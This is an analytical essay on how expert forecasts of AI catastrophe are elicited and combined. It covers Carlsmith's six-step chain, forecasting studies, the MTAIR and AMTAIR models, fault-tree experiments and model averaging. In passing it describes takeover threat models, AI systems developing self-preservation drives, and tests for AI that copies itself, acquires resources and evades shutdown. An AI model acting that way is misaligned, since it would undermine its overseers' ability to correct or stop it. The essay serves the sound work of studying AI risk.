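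Disputes about forecasts and present facts, which together make up 45 per cent of the roots of disagreement, can mostly be expressed as different numbers. Causal disputes can be parametric or structural. Two people may agree that racing between firms makes accidents more likely but disagree about how much, which is parametric. If one of them denies the link altogether, they may need different diagrams. The two people Koçak and colleagues analyse in most detail disagree in both ways. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, expects discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lasting advantage, and countermeasures to keep up with threats. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks that permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that nobody gets a second chance after a catastrophe.

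LeCun could enter a very low value for Carlsmith's fifth condition and get a total that matches his view. But by his reasoning, a rule that confined powerful AI to a few firms would remove a protection, and Carlsmith's chain of conditions can't represent that. So the 40.1 per cent figure doesn't measure structural disagreement, and the study doesn't give the share of disagreement that is structural.

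There are other reasons for caution. All the speakers were guests on one podcast, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover the later sorting of disputes into types. The choice of types also affects the result. An abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* names only definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, whereas the current version counts forecasts separately and classifies a quarter of the root disputes as forecasts. Neither list has a type for disagreements about evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues found near the bottom of many arguments. Their concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics mostly didn't and said they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

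*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveys 111 AI experts and finds two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation. Overall, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives. Some of these experts may, like expert E, reject the misalignment variable and so have no number to enter for it, while others may just think goals are unlikely and would enter a low number.

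Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and it may exist partly because people who worry about these risks read more about them. Respondents' views barely changed when Field gave them short passages about AI safety. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey.

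### Experts without a number

The second step of the charge is true of the arithmetic, which can't use written comments, but often false of the questionnaire, which can collect them. Open Philanthropy's reviewers wrote long comments beside their numbers, and FRI's participants gave reasons on its platform. This information is lost when somebody summarises the responses.

Some experts may have no probability to give. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any mental state that a subjective probability of AI catastrophe would represent well. It suggests they are more likely to set the hypothesis aside because they see too little evidence for it. This is only an impression, but it resembles the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, who decline to estimate. If such people also decline to answer surveys,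 the reported spread covers only experts who are willing to think in probabilities.

### The branch that nobody drew

Experts who drop out or object know that the form doesn't suit them, but others may adopt its structure without noticing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a tree of reasons why a car fails to start. They asked people how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and another saw it without three of its branches. Both versions had a branch for "all other problems", where the second group should have counted failures from the missing branches.

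| Cause | Full tree | Three branches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

With three branches hidden, the last row should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8. It rose only to 14.0, and people assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. A third group saw the tree without the other three named branches and put 22.7 in the last row, when it should have put 61.1. Experienced mechanics also gave too little to the missing causes. *Fault Trees* reports that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two.

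Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three proposed explanations for the missing weight: people can't easily think of the hidden causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs under, and they trust whoever drew the tree. Russo and Kolzow found that the first broadly threatens such estimates and that the second adds to the problem.

The response described in the third explanation would be sensible in some settings. If Carlsmith leaves a route off his list, a reviewer may infer that he considered it and found it negligible. Carlsmith estimated that the omitted routes add "a percentage point or two", but his form didn't ask the reviewers for their own estimate.

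Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why splitting a branch gives it more weight. In their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description A has some amount of support, s(A). The probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Their main assumption is that listing the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities, so the parts together have at least as much support as the category described in one phrase. In one of their studies, students estimated how often people die of various causes. Those who judged natural causes as a single category gave 58 per cent. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and homicide, students gave 32 per cent for the single category and a total of 53 for its parts.

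Suppose, with invented numbers, that "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 4, which gives catastrophe a probability of 20 per cent. The wording of a questionnaire could change that probability without any new evidence. If it split catastrophe into takeover, gradual disempowerment and misuse, the support for catastrophe might rise to 1.5, and its probability to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27 per cent. If it instead listed several ways in which things could turn out well, the support for no catastrophe might rise to 6, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 1 / 7, or 14 per cent.

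Both experiments concern lists of alternatives, where any one branch is enough. Carlsmith's six conditions must all hold, so these results don't show that his chain lowers estimates. They apply more directly to a list of separate routes to disaster, or to his restatement of the argument as six ways of avoiding disaster. They are also relevant to routes the chain leaves out, because a reviewer working through the six conditions may not think of another route that would otherwise have worried them.

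This evidence supports the third step of the charge more strongly than the reviewers' behaviour does, because it doesn't depend on anyone misreporting a belief. An expert can honestly give six answers and a total that agree because the form influenced them all. But the evidence concerns cars and death rates, and nobody has run the matching experiment on AI risk, giving some experts a short list of routes and others a longer one.

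### What goes missing in the averages

People who combine experts' answers leave some information out. MTAIR's model returned "null" for reviewers with incomplete rows, and Carlsmith averaged two sets of forecasts from a superforecaster who had objected to a definition. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, about 2 per cent of the total, as logically incoherent. A person's overall probability has to lie between the probability if some event happens and the probability if it doesn't, so somebody who says 5 per cent overall, 8 per cent with the event and 6 per cent without it has contradicted themselves. Such answers can come from haste, or from answering the overall question with one structure in mind and the conditional questions with another.

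Dropping 2 per cent of forecasts can't explain a gap of 20 percentage points. Medians probably hide more disagreement than dropped forecasts do. The concerned group's median after deadly AI incidents was 17 per cent, but one member gave 6 and another gave 90, and their views imply opposite policies on warnings. Readers can recover these differences from the individual answers and reasons that FRI and Open Philanthropy published. The fourth step is therefore true of many summaries, but not of the fuller records behind some of them.

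### Letting experts choose the variables

If a fixed structure hides the real disagreement, letting experts choose their own variables should help reveal it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial test. FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

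The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each question would be expected to change a forecaster's mind, as a share of the change that would come from knowing the outcome for certain. They compared 13 of the questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

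A list of questions that other people find interesting can miss most of what would change an expert's mind. Interviewees raised alignment and concrete harms much more often than platform users did. Harms made up 20 per cent of the interviewees' questions and 7 per cent of those on the platforms. But Carlsmith, unlike users of a forecasting platform, chose his conditions for their bearing on extinction, and nobody has compared the interview questions with his conditions. The eight judges were also all relatively skeptical superforecasters, while most of the questions came from worried experts.

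Participants in the adversarial collaboration went further and searched together for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

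About 95 per cent of the disagreement therefore remained even when the experts could choose their own variables. Part of the reason may be the 2030 limit, because the two sides expect to differ most about later decades. But the finding counts against the simple claim that experts would see where they really differ if they didn't have to use a fixed structure. The two sides also differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group would have updated strongly if well-known alignment researchers became less worried, but the median skeptic would not have updated at all.

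### What shared questions make possible

One argument for a fixed structure is that it lets readers compare experts' answers question by question. Because Carlsmith and Soares answered the same six questions, a reader can see that they differ most about the difficulty of alignment and the chance of stopping a disaster once it has begun. In FRI's study, both the concerned group and the skeptics put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields at about 90 per cent by 2100, which rules out a popular explanation, that they disagree about whether such AI will arrive this century. But that agreement hid a disagreement about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three skeptics said never.

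A fixed structure also takes less of experts' time. An expert can answer six questions in an afternoon, or less if they know the report. The conditional-trees project needed more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues advise others to write only one or two forecasting questions per interview. FRI's skeptics worked for about two weeks each. Few experts would agree to work that long, and those who did would probably be unusual.

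A breakdown can also make estimates more accurate, if it has the right form. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on coloured marbles. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which has a 48 per cent chance, to a 50 per cent bet. Most also preferred the 50 per cent bet to betting on at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance. People seem to overrate events that need many things to happen and underrate events that can happen in many ways. If a catastrophe needs six conditions, a direct guess may be too high, and Carlsmith's method corrects it. If any of several failures is enough, a direct guess may be too low, and his method won't help.

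Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested when breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improves an estimate. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, some directly and some in parts. The breakdown helped when the answer was both extreme and uncertain, and otherwise often made the estimates worse. The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and for someone who thinks it very unlikely it is also extreme. A pessimist whose estimate is closer to the middle, such as 50 per cent, therefore has less reason than a skeptic to expect the breakdown to help. But the quantities in the study had known answers, so MacGregor and Armstrong could check the breakdown against them, which no one can do for an AI catastrophe.

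### When the charge holds

A report with a fixed structure hides the real disagreement when three conditions all hold. First, some experts would structure the problem differently from the form, in a way that matters for the report's purpose. Second, the form gives them nowhere to show this, such as a separate total, a line for other routes or a space for comments. Third, readers get only the combined result. Open Philanthropy's published reviews meet the first condition but not the other two, since each reviewer could give a separate total and anyone can read the comments. MTAIR's median of 9.15 per cent, which rests on much the same answers, meets all three for a reader who sees only that figure.

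How far to trust a form depends on its purpose, because it can accurately record how worried people are while misrepresenting why. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a total that follows from their steps, and even Soares could express most of his pessimism in them. The spread of the reviewers' totals is a fairly reliable summary of how much they disagree about his question, though the form may have influenced some totals. The six probabilities are a much less reliable account of what experts think a given policy would do, since the chain has no place for warnings that help, restrictions that backfire or growth that turns out to be a good sign.

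Someone reading the report of an elicitation can look for these signs of trouble:

- **No separate total.** If the organisers didn't ask for an overall estimate apart from the steps, nobody can tell whether the steps add up to what the experts believe.
- **Totals that don't match the product.** One mismatch may be a slip. Several, as with five of the 21 superforecasters, suggest that people misread the questions or rejected the structure, and the report should say which.
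- **A changing number of respondents.** If some questions have fewer answers than others, somebody abstained, and it matters whether they were optimists or pessimists. Very small values such as 0.01 per cent may also be abstentions in disguise.
- **A missing or tiny "other" branch.** The fault-tree experiments suggest that people will give it too little weight even when it is there.
- **Comments that keep asking for the same variable.** Five of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers brought up warning shots.
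- **A gap that depends on the deadline or the outcome.** If a broader definition or a longer period would bring the groups much closer, as it did for FRI's participants, the headline describes the question at least as much as the experts.
- **Advice about interventions that nobody asked the experts about.** An expert may expect a measure aimed at one step to change the others too.
- **Only medians or averages.** They can't show whether the experts disagree about the size of an effect or about its direction.

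## How to elicit several rival structures

Most of these signs appear when experts fill in one structure that somebody else built. Organisers could ask experts for structures first and numbers afterwards. Recent models of AI misuse don't do this, but two projects have looked for ways to work with rival structures of AI catastrophe, and there are precedents in other fields.

### Current practice

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how SaferAI, a French non-profit, models the misuse of AI. The team picks a scenario, such as a gang that locks a small firm's files and demands a ransom, and breaks the expected harm into four factors:

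damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

It then splits the third factor into the steps of an attack, all of which must succeed.

Outside experts supply the numbers under the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, everyone answers again, and the organisers combine the second set. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

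The panel has little say over the structure of the models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list, and one expert reviewed each model before anyone estimated the effect of AI. The team typically accepted a reviewer's changes to the values. The panel later discussed its estimates and the reasons for them, but the protocol has no stage at which panel members can add or remove steps in a model.

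The team tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that an expert will notice a wrong number, but nobody tested whether the reviewer would notice a deleted step. The experiments with fault trees for cars suggest that a missing step would be harder to spot.

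Even this limited exercise took a lot of expert time. The ransomware model had ten factors, and the panel estimated each at five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest test problem that the AI could solve. Each expert therefore gave 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, in each of the two rounds, along with written reasons. The team approached 43 experts and nine took part. One model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work, so the human panel covered only the ransomware model, and the team used a language model playing five invented experts to produce estimates at scale.

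Murray and colleagues recognise that rival structures can arise inside a step. If a step is very narrow, experts may each imagine a different way of carrying it out, and their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. They therefore keep some steps broad, so that each expert can allow for every route they think possible. This keeps the overall estimate coherent but hides the experts' reasons. Suppose two experts both give a gang a 30 per cent chance of getting into a firm's network, one because of deceptive emails and the other because of unpatched software. They would still disagree about the value of a better email filter.

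A modeller can account for routes the model omits by adding a *leak term*, the probability that the outcome happens through one of them. Carlsmith's extra "percentage point or two" is an informal leak term. The SaferAI team set its leak terms to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that the models don't include every path.

Murray and colleagues describe a framework by Rodriguez and others that divides the same danger differently, by identifying the most expensive steps of an attack and measuring how far AI reduces their cost. They regard the two approaches as complementary. If a panel receives only one, its answers can't show which it would have chosen.

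### Published models as competing experts

The MTAIR project, which built the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, proposed to treat conflicting models as if they were competing experts. Its members thought that the choice between a catastrophe chain and a survival chain was itself something to be uncertain about. They suggested four additions to Carlsmith's six steps:

| Candidate | How it differs from Carlsmith's chain |
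|---|---|
| Survival chain | Catastrophe follows unless people get technical alignment, decisions about deployment, and coordination right |
| Shortened chain | One question about when artificial general intelligence arrives, one about the difficulty of alignment, and one about the chance of a takeover |
| Detailed technical model | Starts from specific assumptions about how developers will train advanced AI, as in Ajeya Cotra's argument that the easiest path ends in takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures |
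| Range of alignment difficulty | Replaces the yes-or-no question about misalignment with several levels of difficulty, each with its own chance of success |

These candidates are rivals to different degrees. The shortened chain mostly merges Carlsmith's steps, so someone with consistent beliefs should get about the same total from both. It is more useful for testing whether the number of steps affects people's answers. The detailed technical model gives a stronger conclusion, but only if its assumptions hold, so it needs a second branch for cases where they don't.

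Asking about a range of difficulty gives information that a yes-or-no question misses. Suppose an expert gives alignment a 40 per cent chance of being easy, 40 per cent of being moderately hard and 20 per cent of being very hard, and puts the chance of a takeover in those worlds at 1, 10 and 70 per cent respectively. The overall chance of a takeover is then 18.4 per cent, and about three-quarters of it comes from the very hard worlds. A funder could then ask whether a research programme would help in the very hard worlds or only in the moderately hard ones.

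MTAIR built only one full model, Carlsmith's, and placed several arguments from the *outside view* beside it. These arguments reason from how similar cases or predictions turned out. One is an analogy between advanced AI and a new species that might displace humans, and another is based on the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. The user gives each argument a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports an AI catastrophe. These arguments are easy to add because they have no steps to reconcile with Carlsmith's.

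Adding a second causal model would be much harder. The project's members found that arguments about AI risk often rest on incompatible concepts, and that counting the arguments on each side doesn't work because many share the same assumptions. A published model also contains no answer to a question its author never considered, whereas an expert can think about a new question when asked.

### Extracting structures from written arguments

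Valentin Meyer's AMTAIR, an automated successor to MTAIR, uses language models to turn written arguments into causal networks. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of his thesis, Meyer estimates that MTAIR needed 200 to 400 hours of expert work to formalise a single argument by hand. If a machine could do most of that work, organisers could compare dozens of published arguments.

AMTAIR works in two stages. A language model first reads the text and writes an indented list of claims, with each claim beneath the one it influences. A person can correct this list before the second stage adds a probability for each claim under each combination of its causes. Software then converts the result into an interactive Bayesian network.

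Even a short text can have more than one reasonable structure. *Appendix M* of the thesis uses a two-sentence passage about advanced AI systems that will probably seek resources and protect themselves, with catastrophic results if nobody aligns them carefully. It sets out two ways of reading it:

```
First reading
advanced AI ──> unaligned drive for survival and resources ──> catastrophe

Second reading
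advanced AI ──> AI seeks resources ───┐
advanced AI ──> AI protects itself ───┼──> catastrophe
lack of careful alignment ────────────┘
```

Meyer considers both reasonable. But only the second has a separate variable for alignment, so only it can represent an intervention that changes alignment without changing the AI's drives.

Because there may be no single correct network, Meyer compared AMTAIR's output with human judgements. He reports these results:

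- **Structure.** For well-organised arguments, the F1 score was about 0.75 to 0.80. This score combines the share of extracted links that are right with the share of the right links that the system finds.
- **Style of writing.** Performance was about 20 per cent worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers.
- **Probabilities.** The system came within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 per cent of cases.

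These errors would matter for an argument like Carlsmith's. A system that finds each link 80 per cent of the time would find all six only about a quarter of the time, if its errors are independent. An error of 0.15 in the third condition's probability alone could move Carlsmith's total from 5.1 per cent to 3.2 or 7.1. If every condition were off by that much in the same direction, the total could fall to 0.8 per cent or rise to 18.

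Meyer gives no sample sizes for these figures, and he ran out of time to build the test set he wanted, which would have had more than 100 arguments and several expert readings of each. Newer language models might score better, but their scores would still depend on whose reading is treated as correct.

Two people also mapped arguments by hand, working separately. They agreed on roughly 85 per cent of the main causal links and about 70 per cent of the variables, but their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. *Appendix N* describes one of their texts, a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI might add to existential risk. Both readers found the same main pathways but named them differently, and their probabilities differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. Both struggled with passages about feedback between AI development and international politics. Each spent four to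 six hours on the job.

In *Discussion*, the thesis's chapter on limitations, Meyer expects experts to agree more about causal structure than about probabilities. The hand-mapping results show only that two readers can agree about what one text means, which is no evidence that two authors with different views of AI would draw similar networks.

The same chapter describes errors that would remain even if the system extracted explicit links more accurately. One example is a sentence saying that alignment may be possible with current methods but that economic incentives make technical solutions look insufficient. A human reader sees that the incentives threaten alignment, while the system might record two unconnected claims. Meyer recommends human review for such cases, and notes that extraction sometimes fails because the original text is ambiguous.

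Summaries can change an argument too. The thesis's list of Carlsmith's premises, which it attributes to an MTAIR model, begins with an 80 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. Carlsmith's first premise was APS systems by 2070, at 65 per cent. Someone comparing this version with another author's network could find a disagreement that Carlsmith never had. An argument's author is best placed to catch such an error, so an extracted network should go back to its author before anybody uses it.

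### Precedents

Seismologists have worked with rival models for decades. To estimate how often the ground beneath a nuclear plant will shake harder than a given amount, they need one model of where and how often earthquakes happen and another of how the shaking weakens with distance. Several published models exist for each. A *logic tree* has a branching point for each choice and a branch for each alternative, so every complete path through the tree is a full model of the hazard. Three models of earthquake sources, four of ground motion and two values for the largest possible earthquake would give 24 complete models. Experts then judge how much weight to give each branch.

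In its 1997 guidance, the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee separated two roles for experts. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, while an *evaluator* must consider all credible models, including ones they dislike. Carlsmith's reviewers had to play both roles at once. A panel on AI could ask Carlsmith and Soares to defend their chains as proponents, then ask others to evaluate those chains.

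Earthquakes are an easier case because seismologists can test their models against recordings of many real earthquakes. Every path through their logic trees also ends in the same quantity, the frequency of strong shaking, whereas rival models of AI catastrophe may not even estimate the same outcome.

A logic tree also can't be built until somebody has written down the alternatives. The decision analyst Simon French addresses this earlier stage in *From Soft to Hard Elicitation* (2022). Research on elicitation has concentrated on numbers, and French argues for more attention to the qualitative work of finding out how people see a problem, which shapes the model that the numbers go into.

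*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, by Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy (2017), models a dispute between Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's arguments. The paper uses a fault tree that Barrett and Baum had developed to show where the two men differ. This helps a reader see which questions matter, but it fits both positions into a tree that the analysts supplied.

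### Drawing the graphs before asking for numbers

The IDEA protocol makes experts answer alone before they discuss anything, so that the first speaker doesn't set everyone else's numbers. Organisers could apply the same rule to structures, since a ready-made breakdown can influence answers in the same way. The procedure would have six steps:

1. **Name the outcome and the deadline.** The organisers supply nothing else. If experts care about different outcomes, each outcome gets its own question.
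2. **Draw alone.** Each expert draws a graph of the events that matter, with an arrow wherever forcing one event to happen would directly change the chance of another.
3. **Match the variables.** The organisers look for events with different names and the same meaning, or the same name and different meanings. They can test a match by writing short scenarios and asking both experts whether the event has happened in each.
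4. **Mark the links.** For every arrow that an expert didn't draw, the organisers ask whether the expert rejects it or just hadn't thought of it.
5. **Return the combined graph.** Each expert checks whether it can express their view, including what they expect an intervention to do. Anyone who finds that it can't keeps a separate graph.
6. **Ask for numbers.** The experts go through the IDEA protocol with the checked graphs.

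Suppose a security researcher and a political scientist both want to estimate the chance that people lose control of AI. They draw these graphs:

```
Security researcher
racing between firms ──> short testing ──> serious accident ──> loss of control

Political scientist
serious accident ──> regulation ──> racing between firms ──> loss of control
serious accident ──> loss of control
```

Only the arrow from a serious accident to loss of control appears in both drawings. When asked about the other arrows, the researcher agrees that accidents lead to regulation but denies that regulation slows the race. The researcher also thinks racing is dangerous only because it leads to poor testing, which causes accidents. The political scientist accepts everything in the researcher's drawing.

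| Link | Researcher's drawing | Political scientist's drawing | After the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing → short testing | Yes | No | Shared |
| Short testing → accident | Yes | No | Shared |
| Accident → loss of control | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Accident → regulation | No | Yes | Shared |
| Regulation → racing | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Racing → loss of control | No | Yes | Disputed |

The drawings alone suggest five disagreements, but there are only two. An organiser who skipped the questions would have treated three oversights as objections.

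Combining the two drawings creates a loop that neither expert drew. Racing leads to short testing, which leads to an accident, which leads to regulation, which affects racing. A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, because its calculation starts from events that have no causes in the graph and works forwards, and every event in a loop has a cause.

Dates often solve this. The researcher was thinking about racing today, and the political scientist about racing after an accident, so the graph needs both:

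```
racing before 2030 ──> short testing ──> serious accident ──> regulation
regulation ──────────> racing after 2030
racing before 2030 ──> racing after 2030
serious accident ────> loss of control
racing after 2030 ───> loss of control
```

The disputed arrows can stay in the graph. An expert who denies a link gives the same probability whether or not the supposed cause happens. With invented numbers, the answers might look like this:

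| Question | Security researcher | Political scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Racing before 2030 | 60% | 60% |
| Short testing, with / without early racing | 70% / 20% | 70% / 20% |
| Serious accident, with / without short testing | 40% / 10% | 40% / 10% |
| Regulation, with / without an accident | 50% / 10% | 50% / 10% |
| Later racing after early racing, with / without regulation | 80% / 80% | 30% / 80% |
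| Later racing after no early racing, with / without regulation | 30% / 30% | 10% / 30% |
| Loss of control after an accident, with / without later racing | 10% / 10% | 20% / 2% |
| Loss of control after no accident, with / without later racing | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| **Total chance of loss of control** | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| **Total if regulation always follows an accident** | 3.3% | 2.4% |

The experts give the same total but disagree about a law that guarantees a response to accidents. The political scientist expects it to remove more than a quarter of the risk, and the researcher expects it to have no effect. The combined graph has turned a structural dispute into a parametric one, as the extra branch for expert B did.

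Adding dates doesn't help if two experts disagree about which of two events causes the other within the same period, or if an expert rejects a variable, as expert E did with misalignment. In these cases the organisers have to keep separate graphs, and their report should give the results of each before any combined figure.

### What it would cost

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so three causes need 8, six need 64 and ten need 1,024. In the example above, the researcher's original drawing needs 7 probabilities, the political scientist's needs 9, and the combined graph needs 15. An expert who denies a link has fewer different questions to answer, because in their view the denied cause can't change the answer. The researcher has only 11.

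Modellers can reduce the burden with a *noisy-OR* rule, which assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. If cause j would produce the effect with probability pⱼ when acting alone, and ℓ is the leak term, then

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the causes that are present

Ten causes then need 11 numbers instead of 1,024. But the rule can't represent a cause that lowers the risk, such as effective regulation, or two causes that are dangerous only together. An organiser who imposes it on every variable makes another structural decision for the experts.

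The organisers' work grows too. If ten experts each draw eight variables, there are 2,880 pairs of variables from different experts that might match. A language model could suggest likely pairs, as AMTAIR's validation work does by comparing the meanings of names, but somebody still has to check them with the experts. Whoever makes the final matches can erase a disagreement by merging two variables. Publishing the original drawings would let others check the merging.

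Drawing the structures may take fairly little time. If each expert takes about as long as Meyer's two readers took to map a paper, ten experts would need 40 to 60 hours in total. Organisers need experts to say which few structures are worth considering, because even five variables allow 29,281 different directed graphs without loops, too many for organisers to list and consider themselves.

To limit the work, a small, deliberately mixed group could draw the graphs and a larger group could supply the numbers. Ideally, each person in the larger group would fill in the graph closest to their own view and at least one rival. Soares did something like this when he answered Carlsmith's six questions despite preferring a survival chain. If many experts filled in both graphs in random order, organisers could estimate how much of the gap between two totals comes from differences between the experts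 and how much from differences in structure.

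## How to weight rival structures, and whether to

An organiser who has collected graphs from experts may still have two or three that nobody can merge. Each gives its own chance of catastrophe, so a minister or funder who wants one figure has to decide how much weight to give each graph.

The usual method is *model averaging*. Let C be the catastrophe, and let Mᵢ be the claim that structure i is the adequate one. The analyst gives each claim a probability wᵢ, its weight, and calculates

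P(C) = w₁ × P(C | M₁) + w₂ × P(C | M₂) + … + wₙ × P(C | Mₙ)

The formula is exact if exactly one of the claims is true, in which case the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Structure | Risk if it is adequate | Weight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe chain | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Survival chain | 70% | 0.2 | 14 points |
| Sceptical model | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.15 points |
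| Average | | | 16.7% |

The survival chain has a fifth of the weight but supplies 84 per cent of the average risk. Moving 0.1 of weight from it to the sceptical model cuts the average by 7 points, to 9.7 per cent, whereas removing the catastrophe chain's whole contribution would cut it by only 2.5 points. In general, moving weight δ from one structure to another changes the average by δ times the difference between their risks. Refining the six numbers in the catastrophe chain could therefore affect the average less than a small change to the survival chain's weight.

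### Weight for a structure nobody listed

The formula assumes that one of the listed structures is adequate. An analyst who doubts this can keep back some weight for the possibility that none of them is, the *residual probability*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it can matter so much. A report on a risk gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

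P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

Ord and colleagues apply this to the safety case for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator. One influential paper used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of the machine producing matter that would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing somewhere, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival, and people could only find themselves on a planet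 that had survived. Two researchers pointed this out after the accelerator had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate was even lower.

The residual matters most for very low estimates. A reader who is 99 per cent sure that Carlsmith's six steps are adequate, and who puts the risk at 1 per cent if they aren't, would raise Thorstad's total from 0.00002 to about 0.01 per cent, which is 500 times higher. The same reader would barely change Carlsmith's 5 per cent. But the chance that every listed model of AI catastrophe is inadequate may be far greater than one in a hundred, and then the residual affects moderate estimates too. With a residual weight of 0.2 in the example above, and the other weights scaled down to fit, the total is

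P(C) = 0.8 × 16.7% + 0.2 × r

where r is the risk if none of the three structures is adequate. The total is 13.3 per cent if r is zero and 33.3 per cent if r is 100 per cent. Leaving the residual out gives the same answer as setting r to 16.7 per cent, so an analyst who omits it has still assumed a value.

A second argument reduces the residual if it is independent of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider that gave three arguments against danger from black holes, each covering the case where the previous one failed. Models of AI catastrophe are seldom so independent. For example, Carlsmith's three-step and six-step versions share an author and a definition of dangerous AI, so a mistake in that definition would affect both.

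### The weights in the MTAIR model

The MTAIR project's interactive model, which combines Carlsmith's six-step causal model with several outside-view arguments, is the clearest working example of weighting rival approaches to AI risk. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, and the user sets the weight of the causal model, so a value of 3 makes it count three times as much. Other sliders divide the causal model's weight among the user's own answers and those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The reviewers all answered the same six questions, so moving these sliders changes the numbers but not the structure. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a diagram in which the weighting logic is a separate block beside the outside-view inputs, and both feed into the final probability.

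A ratio of 3 to 1 most naturally means a weighted average with weights of 75 and 25 per cent. If the causal model has the larger weight and gives 5 per cent, and the user's outside view gives 40, the result is 13.8 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would give 9 per cent, so the ratio has no definite meaning until the modeller also chooses an averaging rule.

The PIBBSS fellows who discussed the model thought it gave the outside view too little weight by default, and suggested a ratio of 1 to 1. On the numbers above, this would raise the result to 22.5 per cent. But the fellows' reasons were sceptical. One was that financial markets did not seem to expect transformative AI soon. A user who shared their doubts might enter an outside view of 1 per cent, and the same change of weight would then lower the result from 4 to 3 per cent.

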